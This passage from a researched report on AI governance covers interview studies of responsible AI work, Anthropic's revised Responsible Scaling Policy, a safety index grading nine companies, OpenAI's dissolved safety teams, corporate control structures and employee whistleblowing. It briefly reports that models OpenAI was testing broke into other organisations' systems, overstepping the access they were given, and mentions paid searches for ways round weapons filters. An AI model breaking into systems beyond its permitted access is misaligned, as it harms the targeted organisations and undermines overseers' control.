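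Independent inspectors could avoid that difficulty. Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and Amodei has called for laws that would place them in AI companies and require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. Until a law or an insurer requires this access, a company can withdraw it, and the three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would do so. By contrast, a reactor owner that shut out the institute's inspectors would have put its insurance at risk.

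## What people who do responsible AI work report

Accident inquiries cover few companies, and only after something has gone wrong. Researchers who want to know how companies treat possible harm day to day mostly ask employees. Many of these employees do responsible AI work, which covers the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI systems.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build or manage AI products. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, with an average of 27 people each. Surveys featured in 28 and workshops in 26, but only two studies ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore a good guide to what staff say about their companies, but a much weaker guide to what makes companies change.

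Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They count as progress the spread of tools including Fairlearn, Microsoft's own software for checking whether an AI system treats groups of people fairly. This is a reason for some caution about the review's positive findings. Microsoft's influence is a less likely explanation for the negative ones, and 87% of the papers they reviewed had at least one academic author.

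### From volunteers to job titles

In 2019, people in charge of ethics at technology companies often had to invent the job. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics or had made it a personal mission. All worked, or had worked, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. The researchers called them "ethics owners" because, in corporate language, the person responsible for a project "owns" it.

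Nearly all the ethics owners said that pressure from outside the company was a main reason their roles existed. Their accounts of staff incentives illustrate the multitask problem. One explained that colleagues were rewarded for launching products and for raising revenue and clicks. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that the researchers attended, people discussed how hard it was to get ethics into annual staff reviews.

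Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and one interviewee said that many volunteers struggled to fit this work into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

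Much of this has since changed. Companies have created jobs such as AI ethics specialist and responsible AI engineer, and Deng and colleagues found that later studies describe more established routines.

| Practice | Typical report up to 2022 | Typical report since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a system treats groups fairly | Individuals improvised tests, often after a public incident | Many companies have set procedures, and some teams start by checking the training data |
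| Making a model's output understandable | Staff devised their own methods with little guidance | Some companies set formal goals and run internal audits |
| Documenting data, design and known problems | Often missing or patchy | Designated staff often do it, and for some it counts towards their performance targets |
| Using published fairness software | Many had never heard of it | Many use it and adapt it to their own products |

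Before 2023, many developers told researchers that fairness or transparency had nothing to do with their work. In more recent studies, even people without a responsible AI role tend to describe them as company priorities.

Each early interview study captured a single moment, so the review mainly adds evidence of this change over time. But the early and late studies mostly questioned different people at different companies. Once responsible AI jobs existed, researchers could recruit the people who held them, who would naturally report more testing than people who had done the work as volunteers. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, which makes the trend more believable, though this is still evidence of what practitioners perceived.

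Performance targets for documentation change what an employee gains from the work, but they also reward something easy to count. A team can fill in every form without changing its product, and some practitioners fear that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that practices such as model cards, which are standard documents describing an AI model, give authority to what people can quantify and push aside the lived experience of those affected.

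### Still second to the launch

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This complaint appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025, so the new jobs have not ended it. The nine practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) also described weak enforcement of ethical standards and pressure to put speed before ethical reflection.

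Product teams usually set the timetable and the budget. Some staff said this left them time for only a superficial check for bias, though they knew how to do a deeper one. Leaders often resisted responsible AI work that would cost money or delay a launch. Responsible AI teams were understaffed, which many studies link to burnout. Start-ups found it even harder than large companies to spare anyone for the work.

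Harms that appear slowly are the most neglected. Rakova and colleagues heard that product teams on short schedules didn't consider measures of long-term outcomes, and that time pressure pushed individuals towards goals that were quick and easy to measure.

The figure of 120 papers includes every paper that mentions the problem, even if only one interviewee raised it. People in most departments would probably also say that they need more time and staff. The review doesn't compare responsible AI teams with others at the same companies, such as lawyers or security engineers, so we can't tell from it whether they fare worse. The specific complaint that leaders resist work that delays a launch is more informative, because the economic models predict it.

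### Four arguments for managers

Employees who can't delay a product themselves have to persuade someone who can. Deng and colleagues found four arguments that practitioners use with their managers or think would work on them.

Teams agree more readily to responsible AI work when they expect it to take little effort. Tools help if they fit into a team's normal routine and explain which test suits which case. But tests that are easy to run can also be easily misused. In 2023 Balayn and colleagues reported that many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model.

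A second argument appeals to long-run profit and reputation. Fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it after it has hurt people, and a careful company may keep its customers' trust and avoid lawsuits. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed would ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" (ProPublica is an investigative news organisation). An ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics "never makes you money" but "can save you a lot of money".

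Practitioners can also point to customer demand. In two recent studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once managers could see that customers wanted it. Meeting this demand could bring in revenue soon, so the argument should appeal to managers focused on the short term. The argument does little for people who are not customers, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software.

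The last argument is regulation, which makes the work a condition of selling the product rather than an optional extra. This argument is most persuasive in companies that already have a strong legal department, and it can work before a law takes effect. Findings about privacy offer some support for it. Privacy consistently came first in four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. European practitioners often said they had learned about privacy through the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law.

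Even so, regulation doesn't guarantee good work. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Deng and colleagues compare this with Lauren Edelman's research on American employers. She found that after anti-discrimination laws passed, employers set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where their treatment of workers had not changed.

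### What the profit argument can buy

Researchers disagree about whether practitioners should rely on the argument that responsible AI is profitable. Zimmer and colleagues argued in 2022 that the long-term financial value of responsible AI should be a core part of a company's strategy. Many practitioners said appealing to this value was one of their main ways of persuading leaders to invest.

Critics of appeals to profit argue that managers persuaded by them will do only the ethics work that profit requires. Practitioners in many studies thought such appeals were more likely to produce surface compliance than real change. In 2024, Hadley and colleagues described companies that followed ethical practices only where these suited their business. An engineer had earlier told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

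An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose fixing a flaw before launch costs $200,000, while a public scandal over it would cost the company $1 million. If journalists have a 30% chance of discovering the flaw, the expected cost of leaving it is $300,000, so fixing it saves money. If the harm is slow and hard to trace, the chance of discovery might be only 5%. The expected cost is then $50,000, and a manager using the same reasoning would leave the flaw in place, although users suffer just as much.

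A manager who cares only about reputation will choose a $20,000 report on the company's principles over the $200,000 fix if the report would calm critics just as well.

No study in the review settles the dispute by comparing the budgets of teams that used different arguments. The evidence is mostly practitioners' impressions of what persuaded their managers. Those impressions fit the economic theory, which suggests that teams can use the profit argument to win real resources for problems likely to embarrass the company soon. It is probably the wrong argument to depend on when the problem is long-term harm to outsiders.

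Competition can weaken responsible AI work further. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company would put itself at a disadvantage by following rules that "don't even exist."

### What happens to an engineer's concern

Most software engineers have no ethics role, but some have ethical doubts about what their employer has asked them to build. Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about such doubts in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them for *It's about power* (2023). The study covered software of all kinds and is not among the 161 in the review. The most common worries were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

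What happened after someone raised a concern depended partly on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer noticed a fault in a simulation of construction cranes. After several widely reported crane accidents, his company was also eager to get its simulations right, and a large investigation traced the fault to a data entry error.

Another engineer suggested that a virtual-reality product should work for people who could use only one hand. She was told that "nobody asked for it", and the company didn't pursue the idea. An engineer at a payday lender objected to payday lending itself but saw no point in telling the founders, since he would in effect be asking them to close the company.

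Engineers' responses ranged from proposing a technical fix or negotiating with managers to resigning in protest. Money worries, insecure immigration status, workplace culture and the company's incentives limited what they felt able to do. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to recognise ethical problems isn't enough, because many who recognise a problem lack the power to fix it. This may be another reason why showing developers a code of ethics made no clear difference in McNamara and colleagues' experiment.

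Companies have their own reasons to fix faults like the one in the crane simulation, so a better test is how they handle a product that works as intended but harms someone else.

### Who agrees to talk, and what nobody checks

Widder and colleagues advertised for people with ethical concerns, partly on channels devoted to software ethics, and they warn that their results can't show how common any concern is. Rakova and colleagues found interviewees through personal recommendations, and committed people tend to recommend others who are also committed. Engineers who never think about ethical questions rarely appear in either kind of study.

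A 2024 survey of 421 developers suggests that many are willing to build ethically questionable products. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of something they worked on at their current company. Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that surveils citizens. The choice was hypothetical, and some respondents may have thought such a tool justified.

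Interviewees may also leave out the most serious cases because they fear for their jobs. Several of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed asked to check the notes for anything that could identify them. Interviewees who are proud of their team may exaggerate its influence.

Still, staff can reliably report some things, such as whether their company requires a fairness test before a release, who has to approve it, and whether the work counts in their annual reviews. If people at many companies independently describe new procedures of this kind, the procedures probably exist, so the interviews are fair evidence that companies have changed their formal requirements.

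Interviews give much weaker evidence that products have become less harmful, because interviewers don't normally inspect the products. A team may run its fairness test faithfully before every release even though the test misses the main problem or managers overrule the result. Interviews could also miss successes. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so some of the best work may never become public.

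Outside audits can fill part of this gap. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems for differences in accuracy by race and gender, without relying on the companies' own accounts. If researchers ran such tests before and after a company set up a responsible AI team, and did the same at companies without one, they would learn much more about the team's effect than from another round of interviews. This would work for unfair error rates, which anyone with access to a product can measure immediately, but it would be much harder for harms that take years to build up.

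The interviews are also weak evidence about the companies now building the most powerful models. Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because fast development and high stakes may create different pressures there.

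## AI companies' promises and ownership structures, checked against what they did

The companies that build the most powerful AI models publish detailed promises about safety. Outsiders can compare these promises with later versions and with what the companies did. The most specific promises are in frontier safety frameworks.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A safety framework names an ability to test for, a threshold, what the company must do if a model crosses it, and who decides. An early example, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in September 2023 and covered catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023).

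One of the abilities was surviving and spreading without human help. A model would cross the threshold if it succeeded at half of a list of related tasks. Before training such a model further, Anthropic had to secure its systems well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal it. Before releasing it, Anthropic had to have leading experts try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from it. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause.

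A model can pass a dangerous threshold during training before anyone notices, so Anthropic planned a safety margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The tests were supposed to raise a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that just missed the warning would therefore be tested again at about four times the warning level, before it became dangerous. If a model did overshoot, Anthropic would lock it away and its executives would consider deleting it.

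A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported each quarter on how well the company was following the policy. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, and the board first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission.

At other companies it is often less clear who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders can override the group that advises them on safety, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind knows which of its internal bodies could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has thresholds but no procedure for applying them to release decisions.

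In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one field the company hadn't designed the tests to establish the policy's sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement.

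Anthropic changed another requirement in May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards. It narrowed the security standard so it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model, arguing that the dangers in question didn't depend on theft by such people. Both changes may have been sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is fixing a badly written rule or relaxing an inconvenient one.

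The policy seems to have changed Anthropic's product. Anthropic (2026) reports that, to comply with the policy, it developed increasingly accurate filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. That is the company's own account of its motives, but the filters exist and restrict what customers can do with the product.

### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

The largest revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the earlier text completely. The table compares the two.

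| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release | Delay promised only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Dangerous models at other companies | No excuse for Anthropic's own models to be dangerous | May form part of the case for going ahead |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic will define them in advance and meet them | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone |
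| Money | Plan finances so that the company can afford a pause | No such promise |
| Public reporting | Share test results where possible | Publish a risk report every three to six months |
| Goals for better safeguards | No public roadmap | A public roadmap, with Anthropic grading its own progress |

Under the new text, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it clearly leads the field, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

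That does not cover a close race against a careless rival. Economic models of an AI race predict that safety commitments will weaken in this situation, and Anthropic's policy more or less provides for this.

Under the revision, Anthropic must now also explain in its risk reports why it believes a model's benefits justify its dangers. If its case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies are creating anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. An outside organisation checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

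Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires outside experts to review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and the published version omits so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic defined "highly capable" as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, and has since revised that definition twice. Under the current version, from July 2026, a model doesn't cross the threshold merely by keeping overall progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. That version also reduced the staff guaranteed to see the complete reports from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic gave secrecy and its rapid growth as reasons. Other cleared staff still receive a lightly edited version.

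### The company's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic's main argument for the revision was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if the most careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

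The company gave other reasons too. The thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The results of a long laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards that future models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

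An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made little sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for it for about a year and that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for how easily people had got the impression that it was binding itself to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

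The impression was reasonable. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, had called the company's commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The 2023 text had also already addressed the argument about competitors. A footnote ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to justify Anthropic's own, citing the danger of a "race to the bottom".

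In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that such promises from AI companies are worth nothing. Many others expected Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, but not to let it interfere much with its business.

In Anthropic's defence, it had always said that the policy would change, and it published the new version with its reasons. But in 2023 it expected most changes to be small. It envisaged loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The February revision met no such condition, so the critics have the stronger case, even if the new policy is wiser.

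Companies don't always act less cautiously after weakening a promise. Under its old policy, Anthropic could put its stricter safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost. Its more expensive pauses and delays came later in 2026, when the policy no longer required it to pause unconditionally. The July accidents and the scrutiny that followed may explain those pauses and delays better than either version of the policy.

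The roadmap gives outsiders something more definite to check. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its goals, launching some ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report. Both are easy to achieve, since a project can start and lead nowhere. A third, harder goal was to develop an in-house method that would find at least as many serious ways around Anthropic's weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders it paid to look for them. The company was only moderately confident that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it succeeded in October 2026, after comparing the method with outsiders' searches from April to September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but it had at least set the goal in advance.

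### Grading promises and conduct

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares nine AI companies in its Summer 2026 index. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mostly from published documents and news reports, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

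| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
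| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. It was the weakest area for the industry as a whole.

The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, in some cases adding conditions about competitors. Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause AI development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify. Neither proposal specified what would trigger a pause or who would judge when it should end.

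The companies' record on military work is more mixed. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military uses. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal is stronger evidence of commitment than a published principle, since it cost the company money. The commitment was limited, though. When reporters pressed Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines, because a person had made the final decision.

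Differences of a few hundredths of a point in the index mean very little. OpenAI has fallen from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, but its score was 0.02 short of a C+. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and some did not grade every area.

The dependence on published documents is a more serious weakness, because a company could improve its grade by publishing more without becoming any safer. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure, and may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to observe. For example, it couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft.

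OpenAI's result shows how much a grade can leave out. The company ranked first in risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Less than six weeks after evidence collection for the index ended, models that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' systems. The risk assessment grade covered which tests companies run, not how closely they watch the models during those tests. Internal monitoring was covered under existential safety, where OpenAI received a D+.

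The institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. One indicator records whether a company has answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. In November 2026 the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

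These two indicators can't explain the order at the top of the table. They are two of ten in one of six areas, so with equal weights they could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.14, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. They could easily decide a close result, such as Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud, because Z.ai, unlike Alibaba Cloud, answered the survey. The institute also doesn't seem to grade companies by how much it likes them, since it condemned the one with the best grade. Its outlook probably affects which subjects it includes, such as existential safety, more than how it ranks companies within them.

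Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, were among the companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Two years later, the index's recommendations to both still included publishing a full one. This is one of the clearest failures to keep a promise, and identifying it doesn't depend on anyone's weighting.

### Safety teams and their computing power

A company's budget can be better evidence of its priorities than its policies are. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than they are. It pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The pledge was serious because computing power is scarce, and whatever a safety team uses is unavailable for products.

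In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than humans. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote when he left that May that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups.

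In February 2026 OpenAI also ended Mission Alignment, a team concerned with the company's stated purpose, and moved its members to other roles. In August it dissolved Preparedness, the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks. This happened a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-written summary of news reports, says that other groups took over Preparedness's duties.

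OpenAI says the work continues elsewhere, which could be true. Researchers who sit with the people building a model may hear about problems sooner than a separate team would. The company also extended its monitoring considerably during the autumn of 2026, after it had disbanded the Preparedness team, so disbanding a team is weak evidence that a company has stopped caring about the team's work.

But spreading safety work across product teams makes it harder to protect and to count. Suppose a company moves 30 full-time safety researchers into product teams and expects them to keep working only on safety. If deadlines cut their safety work to 30% of their time, the company has lost the equivalent of 21 researchers without dismissing anyone. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks predicts this kind of shift when the same person is responsible for both speed and safety. Figures for staff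 and computing power before and after each reorganisation would largely settle whether safety work had shrunk.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted legal structures that are supposed to keep profit from overriding their missions. Both are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting this duty, so it allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to.

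Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees and arrangements meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and the number it could elect was to grow over time. Since April 2026, it has also been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the company needs its approval when choosing the reviewers.

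The trust's best-known decisions have been appointments. Anthropic announced that the trust recently chose Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, as a trustee. The trust also writes a closing commentary for Anthropic (2026), the company's annual report on its public benefit. None of this shows what the trustees would do if executives wanted to release a model the trustees thought too dangerous.

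Anthropic's trust might not have final say over the company. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the founders will largely run the company through a special share of their own, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would take control only once enough founders had left.

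For now, the mission depends mainly on the founders. That protects it from outside investors, who could lose money from a delay but can't replace the managers. The mission is much less protected if the founders come to put growth first. Employees' votes could help the founders overrule the trust, and those employees may hold shares too. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a delay lowered the price by 5%.

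A company controlled by its founders still needs money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. Most of the difference will have to come from customers, lenders or new investors. In Stein's model of short-sighted managers, if a company needs to issue new shares, its managers have a reason to care about the current share price even if nobody can dismiss them.

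Mowshowitz also found a tension between the filing and Anthropic's public statements. He read the filing as Anthropic telling investors that it will fall behind its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development. A month later, Amodei called for a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The two positions are compatible if the limits bind every company. They also fit the February revision, in which Anthropic recommended rules for the whole industry that it wouldn't promise to follow alone.

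As a safeguard, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation and can remove them. In November 2023, under an earlier structure, the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees and investors wanted him back. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

The board complained of a lack of candour, not about a particular release, so the episode wasn't a clean test of whether a non-profit can stop a dangerous product. But it showed that a board with full legal authority may be unable to use it if the staff can leave for a rival and the investors control the money. A share offering would probably make it harder for the board to act, since many more people would immediately lose money if it did.

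### When the law requires the promise

The law now requires some AI companies to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks, which used to be voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework and follow it. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union expects such frameworks under the code of practice for its AI Act. These rules still leave companies much freedom. Under SB 53, for example, a developer largely chooses its own thresholds and may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

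Anthropic presents the laws as a success for its original policy. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks soon after it published its own, and that governments then drew on the same principles. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws.

Amodei describes one way such a practice might spread. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a professional norm among AI researchers can influence companies through recruitment, even though nobody can expel a researcher from the profession. But he is the only source for this claim, and he has an obvious interest in making it.

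Governments may also have influenced the early frameworks more than described above. The leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, and the British government was urging them to adopt such policies. A company that expects regulation has good reason to write its own rules first, whatever its engineers believe. The frameworks that companies adopted voluntarily are therefore only moderate evidence of a norm.

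Once the law requires a company to publish a framework, publishing one is evidence of little more than compliance. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. What a company does beyond the legal minimum is still informative. This is fairly easy to identify at Anthropic, which covers its legal duties in a separate document, so anything its Responsible Scaling Policy adds to them is voluntary.

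Making promises legally binding can also discourage ambitious ones. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may lose some trust, but it may face a penalty if it breaks a framework that the law requires it to follow. Its lawyers will then prefer "we aim to" over "we will", and thresholds that call for judgement over numerical ones. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the framework's minimum content itself, but it would need to know which thresholds matter, and Anthropic found that hard to determine even for its own models.

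## When employees object: letters, resignations and whistleblowing

Employees are often the first to know when a company is not keeping its safety promises. They can leave or complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Managers have more reason to listen to someone who could easily find another job. But the people who care most about a problem may leave first, and then nobody presses for change. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the railway could rely on public money to cover its losses.

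Some employees turn to whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Letters, resignations and whistleblowing can all attract a lot of attention without changing what a company does, so the important questions are how the company responded and whether the response lasted.

### Google's drone contract

In 2017 Google began working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned.

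In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. That autumn Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

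Project Maven is one of the clearest cases of employees changing a technology company's decision. Google employees asked for something specific that the company had the power to grant. The contract was also small by Google's standards, and engineers who understood AI were scarce and expensive to replace.

The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, so the protest may have done little to change how the military used AI. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that an engineer's refusal to do unsafe work achieves much more if the likely replacements would also refuse, and the same applies to companies.

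Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and its AI leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. Employees seemed to have less influence by then. In 2024 Google had dismissed dozens of people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In the economic models, a norm of fixed strength fails once the reward for breaking it is high enough, and military AI had become a much bigger business since 2018.

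### OpenAI's exit agreements

A former employee may know a company's secrets and no longer needs its salary, so she is in a good position to criticise it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares in its profits that they had already earned.

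This could be a severe penalty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The agreements were also likely to mislead outsiders, who might have assumed that former employees who didn't criticise OpenAI had few complaints, when they may have kept quiet to protect their shares.

Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within days of the report, the company told former employees that it would not take back their shares and released most of them from the promise. Former employees could check this change in the rules against their own paperwork. It was also a small concession compared with delaying a product.

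In June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes them as eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

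Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in an accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later acknowledged running a small test with an early version of the model.

Confidentiality agreements partly explain this vagueness, since people still bound by them can't publish test results. Platformer also pointed out that the letter included little about what safe development would look like. Confidentiality doesn't explain that lack of detail, because the signatories could have described safe development without revealing secrets.

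OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline, which can help a warning reach someone but doesn't ensure that the company acts on it. In 2026, two OpenAI employees warned top executives about poor monitoring, and by their account the company added no safeguards.

### A letter that the bosses signed

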